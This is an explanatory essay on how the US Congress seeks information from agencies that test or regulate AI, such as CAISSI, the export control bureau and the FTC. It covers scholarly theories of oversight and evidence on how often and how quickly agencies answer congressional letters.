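# Can Legislatures Oversee AI-Regulating Agencies by Asking for Information?

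## How legislatures ask agencies for information, and what counts as success

Legislative oversight is a legislature's review of how government agencies carry out the laws it has passed. Legislatures seldom write technical rules themselves. They pass a statute, leave the details to an agency, and later ask the agency what it did. The United States Congress has sought information this way since 1792, when the House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate a military defeat under General Arthur St. Clair and called for the government's papers. According to the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the Congressional Research Service's handbook for members and staff, President Washington decided to hand over what "the public good would permit" and to refuse what would injure the public. Presidents still use both parts of that reasoning.

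Several federal agencies now test artificial intelligence (AI) models, control the export of AI chips or police AI products. Members of Congress try to follow that work with the same letters, hearings and audits they use for farm subsidies and veterans' hospitals.

### Why the agency knows more than the legislature

When Congress delegates a task to an agency, the agency learns things on the job that Congress does not. The agency may also have its own aims, such as protecting its budget, staying on good terms with the companies it deals with, or pleasing the president. Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which Congress is the principal and the agency is the agent.

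Congress lacks the facts that the agency has collected, and it cannot see how hard the agency worked to collect them. Suppose a company releases an AI model and six months pass without an accident. Congress cannot tell whether the agency tested the model carefully, skimped on testing and got lucky, or found a flaw and did not report it.

The federal government's AI testing centre shows how wide the gap can be. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently CAISI) is a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that examines models before companies release them. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of leading models that remained unreleased. Developers often supply versions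 with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

A senator who wants to know whether one of those models could help someone build a chemical weapon cannot check directly. The senator can read what the centre publishes, but that source shrank in June 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed accounts that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The centre's home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still carries some work, including an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance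 for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, but guidance on testing models does not replace the test results.

CAISSI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so it depends on what they choose to show it. Congress has the same difficulty with CAISSI. Information therefore reaches a committee through two organisations, each of which may have had reasons to withhold some of it.

A legislature can ask an agency for information, but the agency whose work is in question chooses what to send. Carl Levin and Elise Bean, in their 2018 article *Defining Congressional Oversight and Measuring Its Effectiveness*, trace the law on this to *McGrain v. Daugherty*, the 1927 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to compel testimony. The justices wrote that mere requests often fail and that "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete". Levin, a senator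 from 1979 to 2015, had led many congressional investigations, and Bean had directed his investigative staff.

### Which US agencies regulate AI, and which only use it

The United States has no single AI regulator. At the end of 2026, several agencies with different powers regulate AI, and five matter most for what follows.

- CAISSI tests commercial models for risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and writes voluntary guidelines. Nothing in the task list that NIST publishes lets it block a release.
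- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, controls exports. It decides which advanced chips need a licence for sale abroad, and it can penalise sellers who break the rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, for example when a company lies about what its AI product can do.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets safety standards for vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls. Its powers extend to defective driving software.
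- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, including software that uses AI to read scans.

CAISSI is the newest and the weakest of these. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and describes a dispute over the centre's independence from the White House. Its name follows a September 2026 order in which President Trump told all agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). In June 2026 the centre had no statute of its own, so Congress had no founding law against which to judge its conduct. A House committee advanced a bill that month to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's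 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

How much Congress needs to ask also depends on what an agency already publishes. The highway safety agency crash-tests cars and publishes the results, as ABC News pointed out, so a member of Congress can look them up without asking the agency.

All five bodies regulate or test AI that other people make or use. Federal agencies also use AI themselves, and one agency can do both. For example, the FDA decides whether a manufacturer may sell hospitals a program that reads X-rays, and its own reviewers might use a chatbot to summarise the manufacturer's application. Much of the evidence on AI oversight concerns agencies' own use of AI, because auditors have put a good deal of effort into examining how agencies buy, list and control these systems.

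Evidence about agencies that use AI applies only in part to agencies that regulate it. An agency that uses AI has many of the facts in its own files and can switch the system off. A regulator depends on companies for much of what it knows, may have to protect their trade secrets, and can change their conduct only within its legal powers. Findings about how promptly agencies answer auditors probably hold for both roles, but a finding that agencies repaired a faulty AI system after an audit is weak evidence that an audit would make them better regulators.

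### Letters, hearings and audits

Any member of Congress can write to an agency, alone or with colleagues, and so can any committee. Staff also telephone, ask for briefings and request documents. The Congressional Research Service describes these informal methods as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. No general law requires an agency to answer a letter. Agencies often answer because Congress controls their money and powers, the Senate confirms many of their leaders, and a committee may follow up with a subpoena, which is a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents. Enforcing a subpoena against the executive branch is difficult, however. Federal law makes it a crime to lie to Congress, even when not under oath, but a short answer is legal. The agency may respond with a letter, documents or a private briefing, and the public may see none of it.

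Only a committee or subcommittee can hold an official hearing, and its chair normally chooses the subject and witnesses. Agency officials usually come by invitation, though a subpoena can compel them. They often testify under oath, and members of the two parties take turns questioning them. One senator is enough to take testimony in the Senate, and two members are enough in the House. Hearings usually produce a public transcript.

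A committee can close a hearing to discuss secret matters, and in the House, releasing the testimony then normally takes a majority vote. A committee could hear CAISSI's classified results this way and still be unable to tell voters about them.

In both cases Congress relies on the agency's own account, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies on Congress's behalf, has a legal right to their records. A statute can order a GAO review, and any committee or member can request one, but GAO gives statutory orders and requests from committee leaders priority over those from other members. Levin and Bean note that an investigation may take a year or more. It usually ends in a public report, often with recommendations that the agency is free to reject. One of their examples is a 2017 review of self-driving vehicles, in which GAO advised the Transportation Department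 to draw up a comprehensive plan.

An inspector general does similar work from inside the agency and reports both to its head and to Congress. More than seventy federal agencies have one. Members of Congress can request an inquiry, but the inspector general decides whether to open it unless a statute requires the work. Inspectors general can also start inquiries on their own. They have a legal right to their agency's records, and their audits and investigations end in reports, many of them public. The Commerce Department's inspector general covers both CAISI and the export control bureau, so one office has inside access to two of the five bodies.

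### A chair's request and a ranking member's

The chair of a congressional committee belongs to the majority party, and the ranking member leads the committee's minority. Both may send an agency letters with the same questions, but only the chair has much recourse if the agency ignores them.

The great majority of House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent. Senate ranking members can therefore often hinder a subpoena, though they cannot issue one themselves.

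In May 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal opinions, advised the White House that individual members of Congress, including ranking members, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or committee has delegated it to them. They may still ask for information, and the agency may respond "at its discretion".

Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who then chaired the Judiciary Committee, objected in a letter to President Trump. Grassley argued that the Constitution does not mention committees, that every member needs information in order to vote, and that agencies had always answered individual members voluntarily. He added that most requests from chairs never lead to a subpoena, so the power to compel cannot be what makes a request worth answering. This is a good argument that agencies should answer individual members,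 but it does not give a ranking member any way to make them do so.

Levin and Bean expect the worst results when the president's party also holds the majority in Congress, because the members most eager to ask then cannot compel an answer. That was the case throughout 2026, and the minority asked many of the questions about AI. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were still pressing the White House for answers about a framework it had not published. In November, Maria Cantwell, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to complain that his department was failing to enforce its own export controls (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026). Under the 2017 opinion, the secretary did not have to answer her letter.

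A ranking member's letter can carry more weight if a member of the majority co-signs it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* announced a letter on AI safety that Cantwell signed with Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of a Senate cybersecurity subcommittee. But that letter urged the White House to adopt a policy, and majority members may be more willing to co-sign advice than a demand for documents.

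### Four tests of a request

A request for information has fully succeeded if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Did the agency answer? A reply that deals with the questions counts. An acknowledgement of receipt does not.
2. Did the answer contain something new, meaning a fact that legislators could not have found in public sources?
3. Did conduct change? The agency, or a company it regulates, must have done something that it would not otherwise have done.
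4. Did it happen in time? The delay runs from the day an AI system goes into use, or the day the agency takes a decision about it, to the day the legislature learns of it. Information comes too late if the developer has already replaced the system or nobody can reverse the decision.

A request can get a reply without getting all the information it asked for. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members wrote to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies had replied by 2 September, so a count of replies would record two successes. But *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, complained that the companies had supplied only some information and that neither had met the standard the members had asked for. The letters went to companies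 rather than to an agency, and the judgment that the replies fell short comes from the side that asked the questions.

The third test is the hardest to apply because an agency that changes course after a letter may have planned to do so all along. The test can also miss an effect, since officials who expect questions may behave better before anyone has written to them, which leaves no request to study.

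Letters and hearings are much easier to count, and House rules encourage this by requiring each standing committee to hold at least one hearing on waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement in every 120-day period. A committee can meet that quota without learning anything. The count measures the legislature's activity, whereas all four tests concern what it received in response. The count can even rise because oversight is failing, as when an agency ignores one letter and receives three more. Levin and Bean argue that rewarding members for numerous inquiries may achieve less than encouraging fewer and better ones.

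They propose judging an investigation by its quality, its bipartisanship, its credibility with outsiders and its effect on policy. Quality and policy effect overlap with the tests above. Quality means whether the inquiry produced relevant and useful facts, and policy effect means results such as new enforcement actions, changes in agency practice or new laws. Bipartisanship and credibility may well help an investigation succeed, but a committee can be united and widely respected and still get nothing from the agency.

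Levin and Bean's scheme reflects the long, well-staffed investigations they used to run, and it suits a single letter less well. They concede that their questions may not be objective enough to identify effective investigations reliably. They add that the worst failures may be inquiries that nobody opened, which are hard to measure by any method. They also leave open how long to wait before looking for results, because reforms can take years. When reforms arrive, a bank regulator's rules may still be in force, but an AI model that was new when the committee sent its first letter may no longer be on sale.

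## Three views on whether asking gives control

Scholars disagree about why agencies answer letters that they could legally ignore, and about how much control a legislature gains from the answers.

The deterrence view is that agencies fear what Congress could do next, so even the possibility of a request makes them obey. The autonomy view is that officials can usually resist until their questioners lose interest. The measurement view, held by some people who study AI, is that occasional questions are too slow for a technology that changes in months, so governments should measure AI systems continuously.

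### The deterrence view

Scholars long took the small number of oversight hearings as proof that Congress was not doing its job. McGrath recalls in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control* that oversight was commonly known as "Congress's neglected function". McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) replied in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that these scholars had counted only one kind of oversight.

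They called that kind police patrol oversight. Congress looks for problems itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. In fire alarm oversight, Congress instead sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch an agency and complain when it does something they dislike.

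If the Agriculture Department pays farm subsidies late, farmers notice within weeks and call their representatives. The representatives learn of the problem without searching for it and can earn voters' gratitude by helping. A patrol, in which Congress looks for problems itself, takes up staff time even when the department has done nothing wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore expected members who want to be re-elected to prefer alarms, which rely on complaints like the farmers'. If they were right, a committee that holds few hearings may still know a good deal about its agency.

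McCubbins later worked with Roger Noll and Barry Weingast on the procedures agencies must follow when they make decisions. They treated these procedures as a means of control alongside monitoring, rewards and punishments. For example, requiring an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it gives opponents time to alert Congress.

An alarm alerts Congress to a problem that already exists. To prevent such problems, Congress needs the agency to expect punishment for causing them. Let G be what the agency gains by defying Congress, S what it loses if Congress punishes it, and p the chance that Congress both finds out and punishes it. The agency complies when p × S is greater than G.

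Suppose an agency could save effort worth 10 by skipping some safety tests, but would lose 100 if Congress punished it with, for example, a budget cut and a harsh hearing. It will run the tests as long as it thinks the chance of punishment is above 10 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent, the agency runs the tests every year and Congress never has to punish it.

In their 1982 magazine article *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, Weingast and Moran call this threat a "club behind the door". They also describe quieter influences. Appropriations subcommittees reward agencies that serve their members' constituents, oversight committees influence appointments long before any confirmation hearing, and congressional staff monitor agencies informally. In their account, a hearing is mainly a punishment, and a committee that controls its agency well seldom needs one.

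Their evidence came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In the 1970s the FTC sued the largest oil producers and cereal makers, investigated used-car dealers and undertakers, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. In September 1979 senators attacked it in public hearings. Over the next two years Congress stopped the advertising rule and curbed the commission's powers. Many commentators concluded that Congress had finally regained control of a runaway agency.

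Weingast and Moran thought the FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted until new overseers took over. Most of the rules that drew criticism in 1979 had begun in Congress or followed prodding from it. After the 1976 election, the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC lost almost all its members, and only two of the six who sat on it in 1977 had been there the year before.

The study measured what the senators wanted using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38.

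The commission's cases had also followed the subcommittee's opinions before the break. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, then a new consumer law, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, and a smaller share under older statutes, such as those on fur and textile labels. The academic version, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran 1983), presents the case as a test between the assumption that agencies act independently and the assumption that Congress controls their decisions.

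This is good evidence that the FTC and its subcommittee moved together, but weaker evidence that the FTC was afraid. Michael Pertschuk, who became the commission's chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the Senate Commerce Committee and had written much of the legislation that the FTC enforced. He may have pursued the committee's aims because he shared them.

Even if the threat worked, it worked slowly. More than two years passed between the change of senators and the hearings, and Congress took up to two more to impose its sanctions. The control also belonged to a handful of senators. Weingast and Moran concede that committees may be quite unrepresentative of Congress as a whole, so an agency can obey its committee while most members of Congress remain unhappy with the agency.

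### The autonomy view

Woodrow Wilson made the classic case for doubting congressional control in 1885. Congressional committees may command, he wrote, "but they cannot superintend the execution of their commands". *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) opens with this passage.

Wilson believed that Congress, which wrote the laws and controlled the money, decided all the large questions of policy. But it had little control over officials once they were in post. It had not chosen them and could not dismiss them for incompetence, although any merchant could dismiss a bad clerk. Impeachment was too slow and too drastic for ordinary failures. That left investigation, which might embarrass officials, but they often kept their jobs and salaries and waited for the public to forget. Officials who wanted to hide something could also answer evasively, and Congress had little means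 of checking their answers.

He also noticed that answering questions took agencies a lot of work. A senator preparing a speech could have clerks collecting figures for hours, and departments complained about it. So Congress could be a serious nuisance to an agency without controlling it.

A century later, the political scientist Terry Moe attacked the deterrence view. Its supporters listed the sanctions available to Congress, such as budget cuts, hostile laws and blocked appointments, and used them to explain agencies' good behaviour. This explanation assumed that the sanctions were strong enough to produce that behaviour (in the formula, that p × S exceeds G), which was the point in dispute. Ban and Hill quote a 1987 passage in which Moe calls the theory "little more than an assertion supported by reference to legislative rewards and sanctions".

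Moe also objected that the theory neglected agencies' own motives and resources, which might lead them to ignore or sidestep Congress. In a 2012 survey of the field, *Delegation, Control, and the Study of Public Bureaucracy*, Moe still found its standard approach "limiting and even misleading in important respects".

The threat is probably often weak. A law that restrains an agency needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and the agency's defiance may be the president's own policy. Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development*, stress that presidents have their own constitutional authority and answer to a national electorate, so they do not simply act for Congress.

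Budget cuts can also hurt the committee that makes them. If a senator who wants more AI testing threatens to cut CAISSI's small budget, the centre is unlikely to take the threat seriously, because the cut would reduce testing and leave Congress knowing less.

The threat from congressional committees may have weakened since the FTC's troubles in 1979. Glassman (2025), in *How oversight got overlooked*, argues that Congress weakened its committees for internal reasons and unintentionally weakened its own position in the constitutional order. If so, older evidence that the threat deters agencies overstates what a committee can do to an AI regulator in 2026.

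The autonomy view has problems too. The FTC did not outlast its critics in 1979, and we can't use Wilson's argument to predict which agencies will outlast theirs. Wilson was also describing a much smaller government, long before Congress had GAO's auditors.

### Why a quiet committee proves little

The agency in the earlier example would save 10 by skipping its tests and lose 100 if punished. At a 20 per cent chance of punishment, it runs the tests and Congress has nothing to punish. If the chance falls to 1 per cent, the expected punishment is only 1, so the agency skips the tests every year and Congress punishes it about once a century. Someone who watched for ten years would have roughly a 90 per cent chance of seeing no punishment.

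An outsider would probably see the same quiet committee in both cases, even though Congress has complete control over the tests in the first and almost none in the second. Punishments would be most frequent if the chance of getting caught were just below 10 per cent, where the agency still defies Congress and is caught about once every eleven years. Counting hearings or sanctions therefore cannot settle the dispute between the deterrence and autonomy views.

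In McGrath's model, a lack of investigations can have other causes. A legislator writes a law that gives an official some discretion. The official, who knows more than the legislator about how policies turn out, chooses what to do. The legislator sees the choice and may then investigate, which uses resources. An investigation changes the result to what the legislator wanted, and an official who has broken the law is penalized.

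A legislator does not investigate an agency if the two want nearly the same thing, or if they disagree but an investigation would take too many resources. Hearings become more likely as disagreement grows, and as the committee gains the expertise to hold them with fewer resources. McGrath adds that the threat of an investigation can moderate an agency's choices even when none takes place. A committee that holds few hearings may therefore be influencing the agency through that threat, satisfied with the agency, or short of expert staff.

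In McGrath's model, the legislator can see what the official did, and an investigation corrects the problem. Those two assumptions may not hold for AI. A senator may not know which tests CAISSI ran on an unreleased AI model, and a hearing cannot recall one whose files the public has already downloaded.

Whittington and Carpenter add acquiescence to the list. Congress sometimes accepts what the executive branch has done because resisting is difficult, and then builds on it. CAISSI may be an example, since the executive branch was already running it when a House committee took up the bill to put it into law. If the bill passes, the law will look like Congress's decision, although the executive branch acted first.

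In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) concludes from new data that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) likewise describe committees that spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies. These findings weaken the old complaint that Congress neglects oversight, but they don't show whether the agencies paid attention.

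In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) trace much of the disagreement to assumptions about information. Pessimists assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, while optimists assume that oversight is enough to correct this. Each may be right about some agencies, depending on what legislators can find out and from whom.

### The measurement view

The deterrence and autonomy views are about whether an agency will tell Congress what it knows, but with AI, the agency itself may not know enough. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, gave an early account of this problem. Jess Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge University centre that studies extreme risks, and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic.

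Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments kept being surprised by AI. For example, private companies such as Clearview AI spread facial recognition quickly while policymakers were still working out what to do about it. Governments usually learned about AI by calling experts together, which the pair judged "too ad-hoc and slow". They pointed out that officials managing an economy measure inflation regularly, rather than waiting for a crisis to ask economists whether prices have risen.

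They proposed that governments measure and monitor AI products already in use and progress in AI research, using published papers, standard tests and data on computing costs. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, for instance by testing how often a system makes a certain kind of error. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes.

Facial recognition shows the difference between a single test and monitoring. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project tested commercial systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. The next year NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark admired both efforts but noted that each was a periodic audit. Developers keep changing their systems, so one that passes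 a test in January may behave differently in June.

They still saw a use for expert meetings, which can be the best method when very little is known or a field has just changed quickly. But a government needs regular monitoring to know when to call one. A committee could likewise use monitoring results to decide which agency to question and what to ask.

Under the 2021 proposal, governments would examine products that any customer could buy and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. These examinations would have caught the biased facial recognition systems, but they would not reveal a dangerous ability in a model that only the developer's staff can use.

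*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for much more. Developers would have to report their systems' capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and the law would protect employees who speak out. Otherwise, the paper warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It recommends that governments learn of such systems before developers build them, especially those that can automate AI research.

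The weak point of this view is the quality of the measurements. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that work on identifying the threats is at an early stage and that standard tests often miss important abilities. A regular report on the wrong abilities could reassure Congress when it should worry. Inflation is a poor comparison because economists have had much longer to agree on what to measure.

Under both proposals, better measurement would also inform executive branch officials before the legislature, and those officials could keep the information to themselves. If CAISSI kept testing after the reported halt to its public reports, its staff would still be well informed, but members of Congress would have to ask for the results, which would revive the old dispute about whether agencies answer such requests.

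### Who would raise the alarm about AI?

The fire alarm argument depends on someone complaining. In Hall and Miler's (2008) summary, McCubbins and Schwartz assume that disaffected interests will "invariably" raise the alarm. For that to happen, people must know they have been harmed, connect the harm to something the agency did or failed to do, and reach a legislator who will act. The likelihood of this varies a good deal across the five federal bodies that regulate or test AI.

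| Agency | A possible failure | Who would notice first | Would an alarm work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | It overlooks a defect in driving software | Drivers, crash victims and police | Often, but only after crashes |
| Federal Trade Commission | It ignores false claims about an AI product | Customers and competitors | Fairly well, if customers can check the claims |
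| Food and Drug Administration | It approves software that misses some tumours | Hospitals that compare many scans | Only if somebody makes the comparison |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | It lets restricted chips reach a banned buyer | The buyer and the seller | Poorly, since both profit from silence |
| CAISSI | It misses a dangerous ability in an unreleased model | The developer's staff | Poorly, unless an employee speaks out |

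The patient whose tumour the software missed may never learn that a better program would have found it. Similarly, someone whom a facial recognition system misidentifies sees only one mistake, and it took researchers with a large set of photographs to show a pattern of bias. Researchers can act as the alarm for products they can buy, but they cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself.

The complaints that do reach Congress will probably be mostly about excessive regulation. A chipmaker that cannot get an export licence knows what it has lost and can pay lobbyists to say so. If the bureau grants a licence it should have refused, the people who may suffer from it years later do not know they are at risk. A committee that relied on alarms could therefore hear very little about lax regulation.

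Some alarms would also come too late. McCubbins and Schwartz's method suits harms that Congress can repair, such as a late subsidy that the department can still pay. If a model helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first complaint may come from people who are already infected.

Legal protection for whistleblowers is meant to put the alarm inside the company, where people know about the danger earliest. Supporters of the measurement view have thus borrowed a device from the deterrence view. An employee must still risk a career to raise the alarm, and the protection fails if the developer's staff have not noticed the danger either. For the two bottom rows of the table, Congress would need some form of patrol, whether by auditors, regular tests or compulsory reports.

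### What would settle the argument

Reply rates are the easiest thing to check, but a high rate alone would prove little. A more useful test would compare how agencies answer letters on the same subject from a committee chair and from the ranking member. If agencies answer out of fear, chairs should get more and faster answers, because usually only they can follow up with a subpoena. If both get the same treatment, agencies have some other motive for answering, perhaps habit or courtesy.

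The replies also need to contain new information. On the autonomy view, agencies will send polite letters that repeat what is on their websites. One way to test this is to compare the agencies' answers with what auditors later find in their files.

Changes in conduct are harder to interpret. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight significantly affects agencies, whereas Ban and Hill find that hearings reduced improper government payments only slightly. Ban and Hill measured what a hearing adds to the threat that is always there, so their result does not show that the threat itself has little effect. The FTC study suggests looking instead at whether an agency changes course when its overseers do, even without a hearing.

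The measurement view depends most on how quickly information reaches Congress. If an agency can answer a letter in three weeks and the model stays in use for a year, Congress may not need continuous measurement. But if the answer takes nine months, even an honest and complete reply may describe a model that the company has already replaced. Regular testing alone does not solve this problem, since an agency that tests models every day but reports to Congress once a year can leave legislators almost a year behind.

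## Do agencies answer letters?

Members of Congress contact federal agencies tens of thousands of times a year. Most of these contacts are requests for help with one person's problem, such as a delayed veteran's benefit or a visa application, and an agency can handle them without revealing much about how it works. Researchers have counted the letters fairly well but know much less about the answers, partly because agencies keep poor records of their replies.

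### What members write about

The largest count, in Judge-Lord's *The Effects of Shifting Priorities and Capacity on Elected Officials' Policy Work*, is 611,239 congressional contacts with federal agencies from 2007 to 2020. Judge-Lord, Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer obtained the records through more than 400 requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal documents, and sorted the contacts by hand. *Experienced members of Congress and larger staffs improve constituent services* (2026), the Ford School of Public Policy's announcement of the published article, gives a lower total of more than 511,000, but the pattern is much the same.

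For the average legislator, 84 per cent of contacts were constituency service, which includes help for local companies, charities and town governments as well as individuals. The other 16 per cent concerned policy. The average legislator sent about 84 letters a year to all agencies, so only about 13 would have been about policy, and some of those gave an opinion on a proposed rule rather than asking for information.

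Members write more when they gain power. *The Effects of Shifting Priorities and Capacity on Policy Work*, an earlier draft by Judge-Lord, Grimmer and Powell (2022), estimated that becoming a committee chair raised a member's contacts with agencies by 24 per cent and the share of those contacts that concerned policy by seven percentage points. Becoming a ranking member raised the policy share by three points. Chairs get more staff, which probably explains part of the increase.

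*Who Polices the Administrative State?* (Lowande 2018) tests whether members of Congress write to agencies because they disagree with them. It uses the correspondence logs of 16 agencies, which record about 50,000 contacts from 2007 to 2011. During that period, Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush and replaced many senior officials, which moved some agencies further to the left than others. Other researchers had already estimated these shifts from the officials' political donations. If members wrote because they disagreed, Republicans should have written more to the agencies that moved left, and Democrats less.

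Lowande found no such change. In *Who polices the administrative state?*, his summary for LegBranch, he reports that a member had a 36 per cent chance of contacting a given agency during a two-year Congress. A typical increase in political distance had almost no effect on that chance. Seats on the relevant committee, district interests and poor programme performance mattered more.

Public investigations are more partisan than private letters. Between 1898 and 2014, Congress spent an extra 44 days on investigations when different parties controlled the House and the presidency. Lowande's hunch is that letters are less partisan because few people see them, so a member gains little by using one to attack the other party. He says he has no direct evidence for this beyond the study.

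If he is right, members of both parties might write to a badly run AI regulator, including one their own president controls, provided someone alerted them to the problem.

Members of Congress may rarely write to agencies about a problem that affects everyone a little, such as improper payments. These are payments that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, and they came to $247 billion in fiscal year 2022. Both parties want fewer of them, and Congress has passed five laws on the subject. Ban and Hill checked letters because Congress also oversees agencies outside formal hearings, a point for which they cite Selin and Moore (2023). They searched the logs of 11 agencies for fiscal years 2005 to 2014 and found that only 80 of 34,419 contacts, about one in 430, concerned payment problems, so members evidently preferred to address the subject in hearings.

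The search relied on the descriptions in the logs, so it may have missed some letters, though it would have had to miss a great many to change the overall result. Members have probably written about AI much more often since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but these databases end too early to show it.

### How long a reply takes

Some of the best evidence on replies concerns the Justice Department, which is not one of the five AI bodies. Senators from both parties asked GAO to find out how the department handled letters from Congress, and GAO reported its findings in *Department of Justice* (2022).

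The auditors wanted records for 2012 to 2021. The department said that compiling the data would be difficult and slow, and it used a contractor to produce only the 2012 records. Some of these showed hundreds or thousands of days between the date on a letter and the date the department logged its arrival. The closing dates were unreliable too, because they showed when an attorney marked the file closed, which was sometimes more than two years after the department had sent its reply.

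GAO therefore could not calculate what share of letters the department answered or compare response times across its bureaus, even though GAO has a legal right to agency records. The department withheld the Drug Enforcement Administration's data for 2020 and 2021, citing sensitive information, and removed some data that the FBI had already compiled for the auditors.

The FBI's own records were better. It received 12,290 letters from Congress over the ten years, of which at least 72 per cent concerned constituents and at least 19 per cent concerned oversight. A newer tracking system showed that it received and closed 194 oversight letters between November 2020 and June 2022. These took an average of 75 days, and 17 took more than 180. The FBI closed 182 with a formal letter, and officials said it might have dealt with the other 12 through a briefing, a phone call or some other means.

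The true average is probably longer than 75 days, because that figure omits 27 replies that the FBI was still drafting in May 2022, as well as complex requests that it answers in stages. A letter that arrived in April 2022 could count only if the FBI closed it within weeks. If the 27 unfinished replies eventually took 300 days each, the average for all 221 letters would be about 102 days.

An agency may also close a letter without answering its questions. The Justice Department's policy is to respond to every request for information, but the response may only explain that the department cannot provide what the member wants. At a hearing in August 2022, members complained that the FBI had sometimes written back to say it would not answer their questions. GAO did not judge the content of the replies, so the 75-day figure does not measure whether Congress learned anything new.

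Department officials said replies were delayed because the Office of Legislative Affairs had about 27 staff to handle hundreds of letters a year, every letter was different, and they had to protect national security, open investigations, pending lawsuits and internal discussions. FBI officials added that one reply might cover several letters, that some letters only said thank you, and that some members had left Congress before their answers were ready.

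Internal review also takes time. The Office of Legislative Affairs checked about a quarter of the FBI's draft replies, and each check took an average of 33 days.

The department accepted GAO's recommendations and improved its records. GAO asked again in August 2024 and received usable data the same week. Priority letters that the department logged from January to March 2023 took between 49 and 523 days to answer. In June 2023 the department adopted guidelines that allow 33 days for a reply that the Office of Legislative Affairs can write alone, and 147 days for one that needs input from several bureaus and two senior offices. The older records were too poor to tell whether replies have become faster.

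A question about CAISSI's test results might well need the slower route, because officials at CAISSI, NIST and the Commerce Department might each want to check the draft reply for classified material and companies' trade secrets. This is a guess based on another department's procedures, since the audit did not cover Commerce.

### Letters that get no reply

According to LegBranch, agencies were told early in the first Trump administration to ignore requests from Democrats in Congress, an instruction that members of both parties condemned. The May 2017 legal opinion treated replies to such requests as optional. In a 2021 hearing, one senator said the Justice Department had not answered 28 of the senator's letters between 2017 and 2020. Department officials told GAO that they considered themselves responsive and that they explained why when they could not answer a question.

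The complaint most relevant to AI regulators appears in the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), a statement from the committee's Democrats. On 16 October 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the committee's ranking member, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests "in nearly two years" and had not produced a single document in response. She gave the department until 6 November to comply, and sent a similar complaint to the Energy Department.

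If Commerce ignores a member's letters, that member may learn nothing from either CAISI or the export control bureau. But Lofgren's statement does not list her requests or mention AI. The committee's Democrats filed it under their energy and environment subcommittees, which suggests that many of the letters were about other subjects. Her complaint is therefore only indirect evidence of how Commerce handles questions about AI.

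The statement also gives only one side, with no response from either department. Lofgren said Commerce had not "formally" replied, so it may have responded by phone or in informal briefings.

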